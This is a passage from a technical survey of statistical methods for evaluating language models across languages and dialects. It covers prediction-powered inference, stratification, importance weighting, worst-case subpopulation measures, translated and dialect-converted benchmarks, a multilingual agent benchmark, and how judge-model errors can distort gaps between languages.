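human grades. For $n^* = 200$ and $\rho^2 = 0.7$, the minimum is 60. With 2,000 automatic grades the study needs 65 human grades, and with 400 it needs 100. If the judge is poor, more automatic grades hardly help. When $\rho^2$ is 0.1 and $n^*$ is 100, doubling the automatic grades from 200 to 400 reduces the human grades needed from 95 to 92.

Small groups often have too few human grades to show how the judge's scores relate to human ones. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) learn this relationship from other groups or tasks, where they might find, for example, that the judge rarely uses the bottom of its scale. They use it to adjust the judge's scores for the target group, then correct the adjusted scores with human grades from that group alone.

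Unlike partial pooling, this method does not pull a group's estimated accuracy towards the overall mean. If the judge behaves differently on the target group, the borrowed adjustment may save less human grading, but the group's own human grades still correct the average. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) adds shrinkage to PPI, pulling each group's estimate towards the judge's predictions. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that such shrinkage can reduce the total error over many groups while making the interval for any one of them unreliable.

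Emmenegger and colleagues tested their method on 72 comparisons of how chatbots answered election questions for users who mentioned different races or parties. Human raters scored 40 pairs of answers in each comparison. Borrowing from the other comparisons gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. But with samples this small, a common refinement of PPI that uses the same human scores to choose how much weight to give the judge's scores produced intervals that were too narrow, and a fixed weight was safer.

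### What stratification and allocation save

In stratified PPI, the evaluator divides the answers into strata, estimates the judge's error in each, and weights the results by stratum size. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, used bands of the judge's scores as strata. On summaries in several languages, 300 human grades gave about as narrow an interval as 600 would have without the judge or the strata.

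Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) show in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* that stratifying helps most when the judge's average error differs between strata, for instance when it is too generous in Swahili and too harsh in Yoruba. If its errors are the same everywhere, stratifying gains little, even if the model's accuracy varies widely between strata. The best allocation is a form of Neyman's rule that gives more human grades to strata where the judge's errors vary most.

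Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each step saves. They took datasets that people had already graded in full, hid the grades, and revealed a quarter of them at a time under different sampling rules. They then calculated the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the score from full human grading.

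Dividing answers into ten bands by the judge's score, sampling from each band in proportion to its size, and averaging only the human grades cut the error by 7% to 38% in eight tests on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The best possible linear PPI correction reduced the remaining error by only 1.0% to 5.3%, both in these tests and on 19 question-answering systems. The correction added little because the bands had already separated good answers from bad ones. Much of the improvement that Fisch and colleagues found may therefore come from dividing the answers into bands rather than from the correction.

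Unequal allocation was riskier. Liu and colleagues used the judge's stated confidence to guess where human grades would vary most, and assigned more human grades there. This cut the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. For that system, the judge rated every answer in its top band as almost certainly correct, so the rule cut the number of human grades in that band from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of the answers. If a judge is overconfident in a language it handles poorly, the same rule could assign too few human grades to the answers that most need checking.

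The formulas in Kim's study suggest that unequal allocation usually saves few human grades, even when the evaluator knows how good the judge is in each stratum. With two strata, it reduced the number of human grades by up to 12.9% when the judge predicted 80% of the variation in one stratum and 10% in the other. When the judge predicted 60% and 30%, the reduction was barely 2%.

For most tests, proportional sampling within score bands is a sensible starting point, as Liu and colleagues recommend. But they measured the error of the overall score, so a test that needs a separate score for each language should first set a minimum number of human grades per language. The score bands also have to be wide enough. With 100 human grades, dividing each of four task groups into ten bands left 30 of the 40 bands with only two grades each, and five bands per group worked better.

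All of these methods reduce the need for human grading, so they help only when a group has many more answers than people can grade. If a benchmark has 12 multiple-choice questions in Yoruba, a program can already grade every answer accurately, so the only way to get a more precise Yoruba score is to write more questions.

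## Estimating performance on people the test did not sample

More items and better grading make a score more precise, but the score still describes only the kinds of people and questions in the test. Evaluators have to extrapolate to users who are rare or absent in the test, and the result can be an estimate, a bound or a stress test. An estimate is a best guess at the model's accuracy for the target population. A bound is a limit on that accuracy that holds under certain assumptions. A stress test shows that a model does worse on some unusual kind of input, but not how often users will send it.

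### Weighting the items that exist

Importance weighting produces an estimate by counting some items more than others. If $p(x)$ is how often an input $x$ occurs in the test and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the target population, the item's weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

An input that is twice as common among users as in the test counts double. The weighted average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,s_i$ then estimates accuracy among users, because multiplying the test distribution $p(x)$ by the weight $w(x)$ gives the user distribution $q(x)$.

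Nobody knows the exact probability of a whole message, so evaluators often weight by group instead. In post-stratification, they sort the items into groups after the test exists and multiply each group's score by its share of the target population. (In stratified sampling, they fix the groups before choosing the items.)

Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 items, 20 of them in Swahili, but 30% of its customers write in Swahili. To match the customers, each Swahili item gets a weight of 0.30/0.02 = 15, and each other item gets 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. If the model gets 12 of the 20 Swahili items right (60%) and 882 of the other 980 (90%), the simple average is 89.4% and the weighted average is 81%.

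The weighted figure is less precise, since a single Swahili answer now changes it by 1.5 points. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{20\times 15^2+980\times 0.714^2}\approx 200 .$$

The 1,000 items therefore estimate accuracy about as precisely as 200 items drawn at random from the bank's customers. Even 200 is too high here, because the formula assumes that all results are equally variable, and results vary more at 60% accuracy than at 90%. The actual standard error is 3.4 points, the same as for about 137 random items.

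Adding more items in the other languages would barely help. Even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample size to only 222, while 100 more Swahili items would raise it to 800.

Evaluators can also calculate weights from the text, without group labels. They train a classifier to distinguish test items from a sample of users' messages. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a test item a probability $c$ of coming from a user, the item's weight is $c/(1-c)$. These weights correct only for differences that the classifier can detect.

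### When a group has no items

If the bank's test has no Swahili items, $p(x)$ is zero for every Swahili message, the weight is undefined, and there are no results to multiply by it. This violates the overlap condition, which requires every kind of input that users send to have some chance of appearing in the test.

Software may not report the problem, because many programs rescale the weights to add up to 1. The other languages would then count for 100% of customers, and the estimate would be 90%. That figure is correct only if the model does as well in Swahili as in the other languages, which is what the bank needs to find out.

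Without that assumption, the bank can still calculate bounds on the model's accuracy over all customers. Accuracy would be 63% if the model got every Swahili question wrong and 93% if it got every one right. The range is 30 points wide because Swahili speakers are 30% of customers.

A few new questions narrow the range quickly. If the bank wrote 50 questions in Swahili and the model got 30 right, the 95% interval for all customers would run from about 77% to 85%.

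### Differences that the weights leave out

Weighting can also fail when every group has items in the test. The bank's 20 Swahili items might be translated exam questions, while its customers send short messages that mix Swahili with English. A weight of 15 would correct how much Swahili counts toward the score, but the items would still differ from the messages customers send.

Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into an observable part, which a model's numerical representation of the text (its embedding) captures, and an unobservable part, which the embedding misses. The unobservable part can include facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and features of the text that are plain to a human reader but missing from the embedding. Dialect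 could be one of these features, since embeddings may not separate AAE from Standard English.

Their method starts from an estimate that combines the weights with a predictor, $g$, of the model's loss. The loss $\ell$ is a measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The estimate is

$$\hat L=\mathbb{E}_q[g(x)]+\mathbb{E}_p\big[w(x)\,(\ell-g(x))\big] .$$

As in prediction-powered inference, the first term is the average prediction, here over users' inputs, and the second corrects it with known results, here from the test. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is accurate if either the weights or the predictor is correct. Omitted variables can make both wrong at once, so the researchers add an allowance for them:

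$$L_{\text{worst}}=\hat L+\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu .$$

The evaluator can calculate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the data. $\sigma$ is the typical size of the predictor's errors, and $\nu^2$ is the mean squared weight, which is 5 in the bank's test of 1,000 items. The other three quantities describe the omitted variables:

- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that they would explain.
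- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which the mean squared weight would rise if the weights took them into account.
- $\rho$ measures how closely the resulting errors in the predictor and the weights go together.

The product $\rho C_Y C_D$ is the strength of the omitted variables. It is zero if they have no effect on difficulty or if they are equally common in the test and among users.

The researchers tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using MATH, a set of school competition problems, as the test. They used two altered versions of MATH as targets, one that changed surface details such as the numbers and one that changed the reasoning needed. The doubly robust estimate overestimated the model's true performance on both versions, and by more where the reasoning had changed. Matching the true performance on the problems with changed reasoning also required a much greater assumed strength.

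They repeated the calculation with several ways of representing the text, from word lists to GPT-4.1 itself. With most of them, the mean squared weight was close to 1, the value it would have if the original problems and those that needed new reasoning looked identical. With GPT-4.1 it was much larger. Weights close to 1 can therefore mean either that a test resembles what users send or that the representation does not capture the difference. An evaluator who uses them to check whether a benchmark covers a dialect could be falsely reassured.

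The maths experiments did not test the hardest step, which is choosing the strength in advance, without answers from the target population. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael knew the true results and increased the strength until the bound matched them. For evaluators who lack those results, they suggest pretending that a known variable is missing. For example, the bank could recalculate its weights and predictor without each item's topic, see how strong that omission would have been, and assume that the unknown variables are no stronger. This assumption is only a reasoned guess, since an unrecorded dialect might matter far more than topic.

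Plausible strengths vary widely. In further experiments, the researchers trained small models to minimise the worst-case loss and checked which assumed strength gave the best results on the target data. The best strength was around 0.06 for detecting hate speech when the training comments came from Reddit and the target comments from Gab, another site. It was around 0.8 for rating the emotion in sentences when the training and target sentences differed in the emotion their writers had intended.

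In the bank's test, $\sigma\nu$ is about 0.68 if the predictor uses only each language's error rate. A strength of 0.06 would lower the worst-case accuracy from 81% to 77%, and a strength of 0.8 would lower it to 26%, which is too low to be useful. The bank should therefore publish the bound for several strengths and explain which it considers plausible. The bounds would still need a separate allowance for sampling error, and they cannot cover a language with no items because they require overlap.

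### The worst-served part of the tested population

Importance weighting requires the evaluator to know who the users will be. An evaluator who does not know this can measure how badly the model performs for the worst-off part of the population that the test represents. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines this as the highest average loss over any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data.

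The evaluator first chooses the attributes $Z$ that can define a subpopulation, such as language, region and topic. If $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss for people with those attributes, the worst-case loss is

$$W_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

In finance this is called conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The best $\eta$ is the cut-off between the worst-served share $\alpha$ of people and everyone else.

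Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 95% of users and 60% for the rest. The average error is 7.75%. The worst-served tenth consists of all the users with 60% error and an equal number with 5%, so the cut-off is 5% and

$$W_{0.1}=0.05+\frac{1}{0.1}\times 0.05\times(0.60-0.05)=0.325 .$$

| Smallest share considered ($\alpha$) | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.75% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 18.75% |
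| 10% | 32.5% |
| 5% or less | 60% |

The evaluator can also set the highest acceptable average error and find the smallest $\alpha$ that meets it. For a limit of 20%, the smallest $\alpha$ is about 18%, so the average error is at most 20% in every subpopulation that contains at least 18% of users. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness. A smaller threshold is better because the limit then holds for smaller subpopulations.

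The choice of $\alpha$ sets the size of the smallest group the test protects, because the calculation mixes any smaller group with better-served people. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of a known small group. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they used 5%, the share of the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over. At that size, the loss was up to six times the average.

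$\alpha$ is a share of the test data. If 2% of a test's items are in Swahili, an $\alpha$ of 10% dilutes the Swahili results with other items, even if most users write in Swahili.

The choice of $Z$ can matter even more. Suppose the 5% of users with 60% error speak a particular dialect, and the results and $\alpha$ stay fixed. If $Z$ is dialect, the worst tenth has an error rate of 32.5%. Now suppose $Z$ is only the topic of each question. If dialect speakers make up the same share of users in every topic, and topic itself doesn't affect the error rate, every topic has an error rate of 7.75%, and so does the worst tenth. If $Z$ instead identifies every individual question and answer, the worst tenth includes every wrong answer and has an error rate of 77.5%.

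Nobody observes $\mu(Z)$ directly, so Li and colleagues split the data. They use one part to train a predictor of the loss and the other to calculate the worst-case average, with a correction for the predictor's errors. A small group gives the predictor few examples to learn from, so the results for that group remain uncertain.

They tested the measure on four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images taken up to 2013, the models were all between 59% and 61% accurate. A model based on CLIP did best on the worst-case measure, although another model had the lowest average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate, both overall (56% against 51–53% for the others) and in Africa (38% against 31–33%). This is a single comparison of image models, but the measure identified the best model for later images without using any of those images.

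Earlier researchers usually named the groups in advance and looked for the worst one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a training method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g] .$$

This also covers every possible mixture of the named groups, because no mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst member.

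One test used MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In its training data, negative words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. With standard training, the language model BERT scored 82.5% overall but 65.7% on the worst of six groups, defined by the correct answer and whether a negative word was present. A model that relies on this cue might also misread double negatives in African American English.

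*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts and usually measures performance under subpopulation shift by the worst group's score. In its satellite-image example, a model's accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

A low worst-group score can have causes other than a poor model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient data, notes that the best achievable performance may differ between groups. It also found that estimates for small groups were imprecise. Worst-group scores and worst-case subpopulation performance, like importance weighting, cannot cover a group with no items in the test.

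### Unusual items as stand-ins

If an evaluator cannot get items from a missing group, the most unusual items in an existing dataset might substitute for them. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to calculate how probable each item's wording was. They put the least probable items in the test set, trained other models on the rest, and compared the results with those from random splits.

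| Task | Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, likelihood split | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning questions into database queries (SPIDER) | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 59% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 93% |
| Answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 33% |

The relative figures make the effect look larger than it is. The model made few errors on SNLI's random split, so the 93% rise in errors is a fall of 8.4 points in accuracy.

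The rarity of the test items seems to cause most of the difficulty. When Godbole and Jia reversed their likelihood split of SNLI, training on the unusual items and testing on the common ones, ELECTRA-large scored 96.7%, higher than on the random split. But some of the unusual items were harder for people too. Human accuracy was 88.7% on the random split and 83.6% on the likelihood split.

These experiments also include a direct test of post-stratification. In one version of the SPIDER split, the unusual items required harder database queries on average. The researchers reweighted T5-base's accuracy at each of four difficulty levels on the random split to match the mix in the unusual set. This predicted an accuracy of 77.2%, a drop of about 3 points, but the actual accuracy was 64.8%, a drop of about 16. The model did worse on unusual items at every difficulty level, so adjusting for the mix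 of levels explained only a small part of the drop.

Evaluators seldom control the training of today's large models, but they can report scores separately for the least probable items in a benchmark. These scores show how well a model handles unusual wording, but they are weak evidence about any particular group, because the improbable items in these datasets tended to be longer or to contain more rare words. A model could handle those items well and still misread the habitual *be* of AAE. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that when a dataset has few or no examples of some type, writing new ones may be the only way to test a model on that type.

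### Predicting accuracy from ordinary scores

Another approach uses a model's accuracy on ordinary test data to predict its accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on image tasks and found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. The relationship was often close to a straight line, though it was weaker for some shifts, including one between sets of tissue images. If it also held between languages, an evaluator could fit a line to several models' English and Igbo scores and use it to predict a new model's Igbo score from its English one.

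In Anthropic's February results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro both scored 93.1% in English, but in Igbo they scored 77.9% and 85.3%. A line that predicts Igbo scores from English scores would give both models the same prediction, so it must be wrong by at least 3.7 points for at least one of them.

The pattern may also depend on which benchmarks researchers use. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) focus on spurious correlations, cues that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. If a cue still helps in the shifted data, a model that relies on it will score well on both the original and the shifted data. The researchers derived the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears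 under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still had accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing whether models depend on spurious cues.

The problem also occurs in text. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a university account of the work, reports that the team found spurious correlations in CivilComments, a collection of public comments used to test toxicity detection. The team recommends prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is sensible for testing robustness to misleading cues, but a straight-line relationship can still be useful if the new users differ from the test in the same ways as the shifted data did, which is hard to establish.

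Averaging over the shifted data can also hide subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search shifted test sets for such subsets. In CivilComments, it found one containing about half of the 52,823 shifted items. In a chest X-ray collection, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of them.

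A search for negative correlations might find one by chance, so the researchers checked each subset on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the items that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. Another possible explanation in some cases is noisy data combined with irrelevant features, which *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed can be enough to make the correlation negative.

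It is less clear whether such reversals affect current chatbots. The CivilComments experiment used language models ranging from BERT to GPT-2, which the researchers had trained specifically to detect toxic comments. They also tested general-purpose image-and-text models without training them for the task, and found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the selected image subsets. The researchers caution that these models may have seen the images during their original training, so the result does not show that they are robust.

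Fitting a line usually requires several models' answers to questions in the target language whose correct answers are known. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts models' accuracy without an answer key, using how often the models agree. This could mislead in a language with little training text, because models trained on the same few sources may give the same wrong answers. The method also still requires inputs from the missing group.

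If an evaluator already has Igbo questions with an answer key, testing the new model on them is better than predicting its Igbo performance from its English score. A fitted line is mainly useful when a direct test is impossible or too expensive, for example because Igbo speakers would have to grade thousands of long answers.

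## Writing and grading comparable tests in another language or dialect

To compare a model's performance in Igbo and English, an evaluator needs equally difficult questions and equally strict grading in both languages. If a translation system garbles some of the Igbo questions, or a judge model rejects correct Igbo answers, the tested model will score lower in Igbo even if it works equally well in both languages.

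### Where the questions come from

Evaluators have four main ways to get test items in another language or dialect. Each keeps some features of the original test and adds its own kind of error.

| Source of the items | What stays the same | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Topic, facts and answer key | Mistranslations, lost cues, unnatural wording |
| Human translation | Topic, facts and answer key | Fewer mistranslations, but content that suits another country |
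| Rule-based dialect conversion | Everything except grammar | Sentences that few speakers would write |
| Speakers rewriting existing items | Topic, facts and answer key | Differences between writers |
| Speakers writing new items | Only what the writers agree to match | Differences in topic and difficulty |

Machine translation is the cheapest way to write a test in another language, but the choice of translation system affects the scores. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated about 2,900 English test items into 23 languages to test reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots. Each item had a prompt and two answers, one of which people had preferred. The reward models chose the preferred answer 1 to 3 percentage points more often with translations from Google Translate than with those from NLLB, a weaker system.

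Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish then checked a sample of the Google translations. They agreed with the original preference on 80% to 87% of items before the researchers cleaned the data, and on 94% to 98% afterwards. This rise exaggerates the benefit of cleaning the translations, because most of the disagreements arose when native speakers preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers resolved these cases by talking to the speakers.

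Human translators make fewer mistakes, but their work still needs checking. Professionals translated the sentences in FLORES, and Azime and colleagues attributed Yoruba's low translation scores partly to faults in those translations. Even a perfect translation keeps the content of the original test. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), who built *Global MMLU*, had people label a sample of MMLU's questions and found that 28% required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Models ranked differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on all the questions together.

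Translated American questions can isolate the effect of language, since the model faces the same question in both versions. But a high score on American law in Yoruba is weak evidence that a model can help someone in Lagos. Replacing the American questions with Nigerian ones would make the test more relevant, but part of any gap between the scores in the two languages might then come from the new questions being harder. Reporting a separate score for each kind of question is safer.

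### Converting Standard English into a dialect

For dialects of English, software can replace the translator. Pan and colleagues made their dialect questions with Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites Standard American English using grammatical rules. These are based on a database of features that linguists have recorded in spoken varieties of English. One rule drops forms of the verb "to be", which turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying". Applying all the program's rules for AAE produces "She always be studying", which uses the habitual *be*.

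The main advantage of this method is that an evaluator can apply one rule at a time and measure how much that rule alone lowers a model's accuracy, which is hard to do with sentences people have rewritten freely.

The program's output only approximates how people write, because its rules describe speech and leave out the vocabulary, spelling and typing habits of real messages. To make the test more demanding, the program uses rare rules more often than speakers do, though still less often than common ones. The program's developers asked speakers of several dialects, including AAE, to check the results.

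A rule also has no effect on a sentence that lacks the structure it changes. Of 9,348 BoolQ questions, the program changed 9,077 for AAE but only 3,656 for Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans. Averaging over all 9,348 would understate any Chicano English gap because most of the questions are unchanged, so the evaluator should also report the result for the changed questions alone.

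Pan and colleagues suspect that tests on converted text understate the problem, because Lin and colleagues found that accuracy dropped more on AAE written by speakers than on Multi-VALUE's conversions. The speakers changed more than grammar, so the comparison does not show which of their changes caused the extra errors.

### Text written by speakers

When speakers rewrite existing questions, as they did for ReDial, the original answer key still applies and the wording is what people actually use. But the writers' personal habits become part of the test. If three people rewrite all the questions, the score gap between the original and rewritten versions partly reflects how those three write, so hiring more writers is better than asking the same three for more questions.

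Speakers can also write new questions, such as the Sorani ones about enrolling a child in school. These can cover needs missing from the original benchmark, but they have no matching English version. A model might score lower on them because of the language, the topic or the difficulty. Translating the new questions into English would separate the effect of language from the other two, since the topic and difficulty would be roughly the same in both versions.

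With any of these methods, the evaluator can ask other speakers to answer a sample of the finished questions. If they cannot work out the intended answer either, the question is probably faulty.

### An agent test in ten more languages

Translation errors can be especially damaging in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, because one wrong word can make a task impossible. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how well agents work outside English and how much of the gap with English comes from the test itself. They started from GAIA2, an English benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. In one task, the agent must save 13 apartments, calculate their average price and email it to a broker.

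GAIA2's grading program compares the agent's actions with a list of required ones, and a judge model checks any text the agent writes. A translation therefore has to be consistent throughout. If the task mentions a calendar event by name, the event must have the same name in the calendar and in the list of required actions. The researchers used Google's Gemma 4 31B to translate 640 tasks, the contents of the apps and the expected answers, and gave it a list of terms so that it would translate each name the same way everywhere.

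They tested seven agents, with three attempts at each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved at least once.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
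| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Counting a task as solved after one success in three makes some agents look more reliable than they are. Claude's gap was 9.1 points on this measure but 14.0 points on single attempts, which are closer to what a user experiences. When all three attempts had to succeed, the gap was 17.5 points.

Larger models did not have smaller gaps. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, the gap on single attempts grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. But the largest model also did much better in English, and average accuracy in the other languages rose slightly as a share of English accuracy, from about 55% to 60%. When Claude's reasoning effort was raised from a high setting to a still higher one, its average gap in Italian, Japanese and Turkish narrowed slightly, from 9.2 to 7.8 points.

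The agents generally did worst in Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. One reason was that an agent would search for a name in one script when the app had stored it in another. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that this lowered Claude's score by about 2 points in those languages.

The study's ten languages are Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Hindi, Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues (2026) count classes 0 to 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scale as low-resource. Only Indonesian meets that definition, and none of the ten would if class 3 were excluded. Caciolai and colleagues expect wider gaps in languages with fewer resources, but they have not measured them.

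### Dividing the gap between agent, translation and grader

When an agent fails a task in Hindi that it solved in English, the cause may be the agent, the translation or the grading. To find out how often each was responsible, Caciolai and colleagues examined the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7. They first removed the 8.5% of attempts that had crashed or left nothing to grade.

A language model then compared each failed attempt in a sample with a successful English attempt at the same task and assigned a cause by fixed rules. A failure counted as a translation defect if the translation had changed what the agent needed to do, even if the agent had also made a mistake. It counted as a grading artefact if the translation was sound but the grader had rejected a correct action, and as an agent failure if the inputs were sound and the agent had made a mistake.

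A bad translation tends to make every attempt at a task fail, while an agent's mistake may affect only one attempt. The researchers therefore sampled separately from tasks that Claude never solved in the other language and tasks that it solved on some attempts. They weighted the results by the number of failed attempts in each group.

| Tasks solved in English | Translation defects | Grading artefacts | Agent failures |
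|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved in the other language | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Solved on some attempts in the other language | 12% | 13% | 75% |
| Both, weighted | 34.5% | 10.1% | 55.4% |

The 95% interval for agent failures runs from 50% to 61%, and the one for translation defects from 30% to 39%. Five linguists reviewed 140 of the verdicts and confirmed 128. They could see the model's verdict when judging, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent judgements would be.

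The line between a translation defect and a model failure is sometimes debatable. One task asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" when the user has two American contacts. In English, the singular conflicts with there being two contacts, and Claude asked which one to delete. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and need not mark the plural, and in those languages Claude deleted both. The researchers classed this as a translation defect. But a native speaker might phrase the request that way, and a careful agent would ask before deleting two contacts.

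Other rules made the agent look worse. If Claude made a mistake, corrected it and ended with the right result, the grader could still fail it for taking too many actions, and the analysis counted this as an agent failure.

### How 6.4% can explain so much of the gap

Caciolai and colleagues also report that translation defects made only 6.4% of the 6,056 task–language pairs unsolvable. This is consistent with defects causing 35% of the gap, because the 35% is a share only of the failures on tasks that Claude had solved in English. There were far fewer of those failures than pairs, since Claude solved most of the pairs.

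The researchers reached 6.4% by sorting the pairs that Claude never solved in the other language according to its results in English, and estimating the share of translation defects in each group from a sample:

| Result in English | Pairs never solved in the other language | Share with a translation defect | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 435 | 59% | 257 |
| Solved sometimes | 382 | 16% | 61 |
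| Never solved | 728 | 10% | 72 |
| Total | 1,545 | | 390 (6.4% of 6,056) |

These counts suggest that translation may matter even more on the study's main measure. Claude solved 82.7% of the pairs at least once in English and 74.5% in the other language, a gap of 8.2 points. The 318 defects in the first two rows are 5.3% of all pairs. If Claude could solve all of these tasks with corrected translations, the gap would shrink by about 65%, to about 3 points. The 35% figure is lower because it counts failed attempts, about half of which were on tasks that Claude solved at other times. Translation was seldom the cause of those failures.

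The true share of pairs with a defect is probably higher than 6.4%. The researchers assumed that a translation was sound if Claude solved the task at least once, but they also attributed 12% of the failures on such tasks to translation. These figures are all for Claude. Every agent received the same translations, so defects probably explain a smaller share of an 18-point gap than of a 9-point one.

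A better translation system would probably narrow the measured gap. When a weaker system, Qwen 3.6 27B, translated the same tasks, the two agents tested each scored about 4 points lower. Adding a second model to proofread the translations made no measurable difference. The proofreader changed fewer than 9% of the passages, and nearly all of its changes were stylistic.

### How a judge model distorts a gap

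Two numbers describe the errors of a judge model that marks answers as right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $p$, the pass rate that the evaluator observes is

$$\text{observed}=p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term counts correct answers that pass, and the second counts wrong answers that pass by mistake. If the judge's error rates differ between languages, it can create a gap or hide one:

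| Example | Language | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | English | 80% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 78% |
| | Swahili | 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 66% |
| Hidden gap | English | 80% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 78% |
| | Swahili | 70% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 78.5% |

In the false-gap example, the model is equally accurate in both languages, but its score is 12 points lower in Swahili because the judge rejects more of the correct Swahili answers, perhaps because it misreads them. In the hidden-gap example, the judge passes 40% of the wrong Swahili answers, perhaps because they are fluent and it cannot check the facts. The model therefore scores half a point higher in Swahili, even though it is 10 points less accurate.

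A poor judge also makes models look more alike. Under the formula, the measured difference between two models is their true difference in accuracy multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.70, a true 10-point difference appears as 4 points. A company that uses such a judge to choose a model for Swahili speakers could easily mistake a real advantage for noise.

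### Measured errors by language

In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) took reading-comprehension exercises that people had translated into 122 languages and made a bad version of each by mixing up passages, questions and answers from different exercises. They then had judge models and reward models score both versions in every language. A fair judge would give an exercise the same score in every language, but in languages with less online text, good exercises got lower scores than in English and bad ones got higher scores.

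Prometheus 2, an open judge model, gave one good exercise a score of 5 in English and 1 in Malayalam. Its feedback on the English version described the question as clear and focused, while its feedback on the Malayalam version described it as unrelated to the passage. It gave a bad exercise 1 in English and 5 in Amharic. The models tested are now two years old, but the test design is still useful because it doesn't need human graders in each language.

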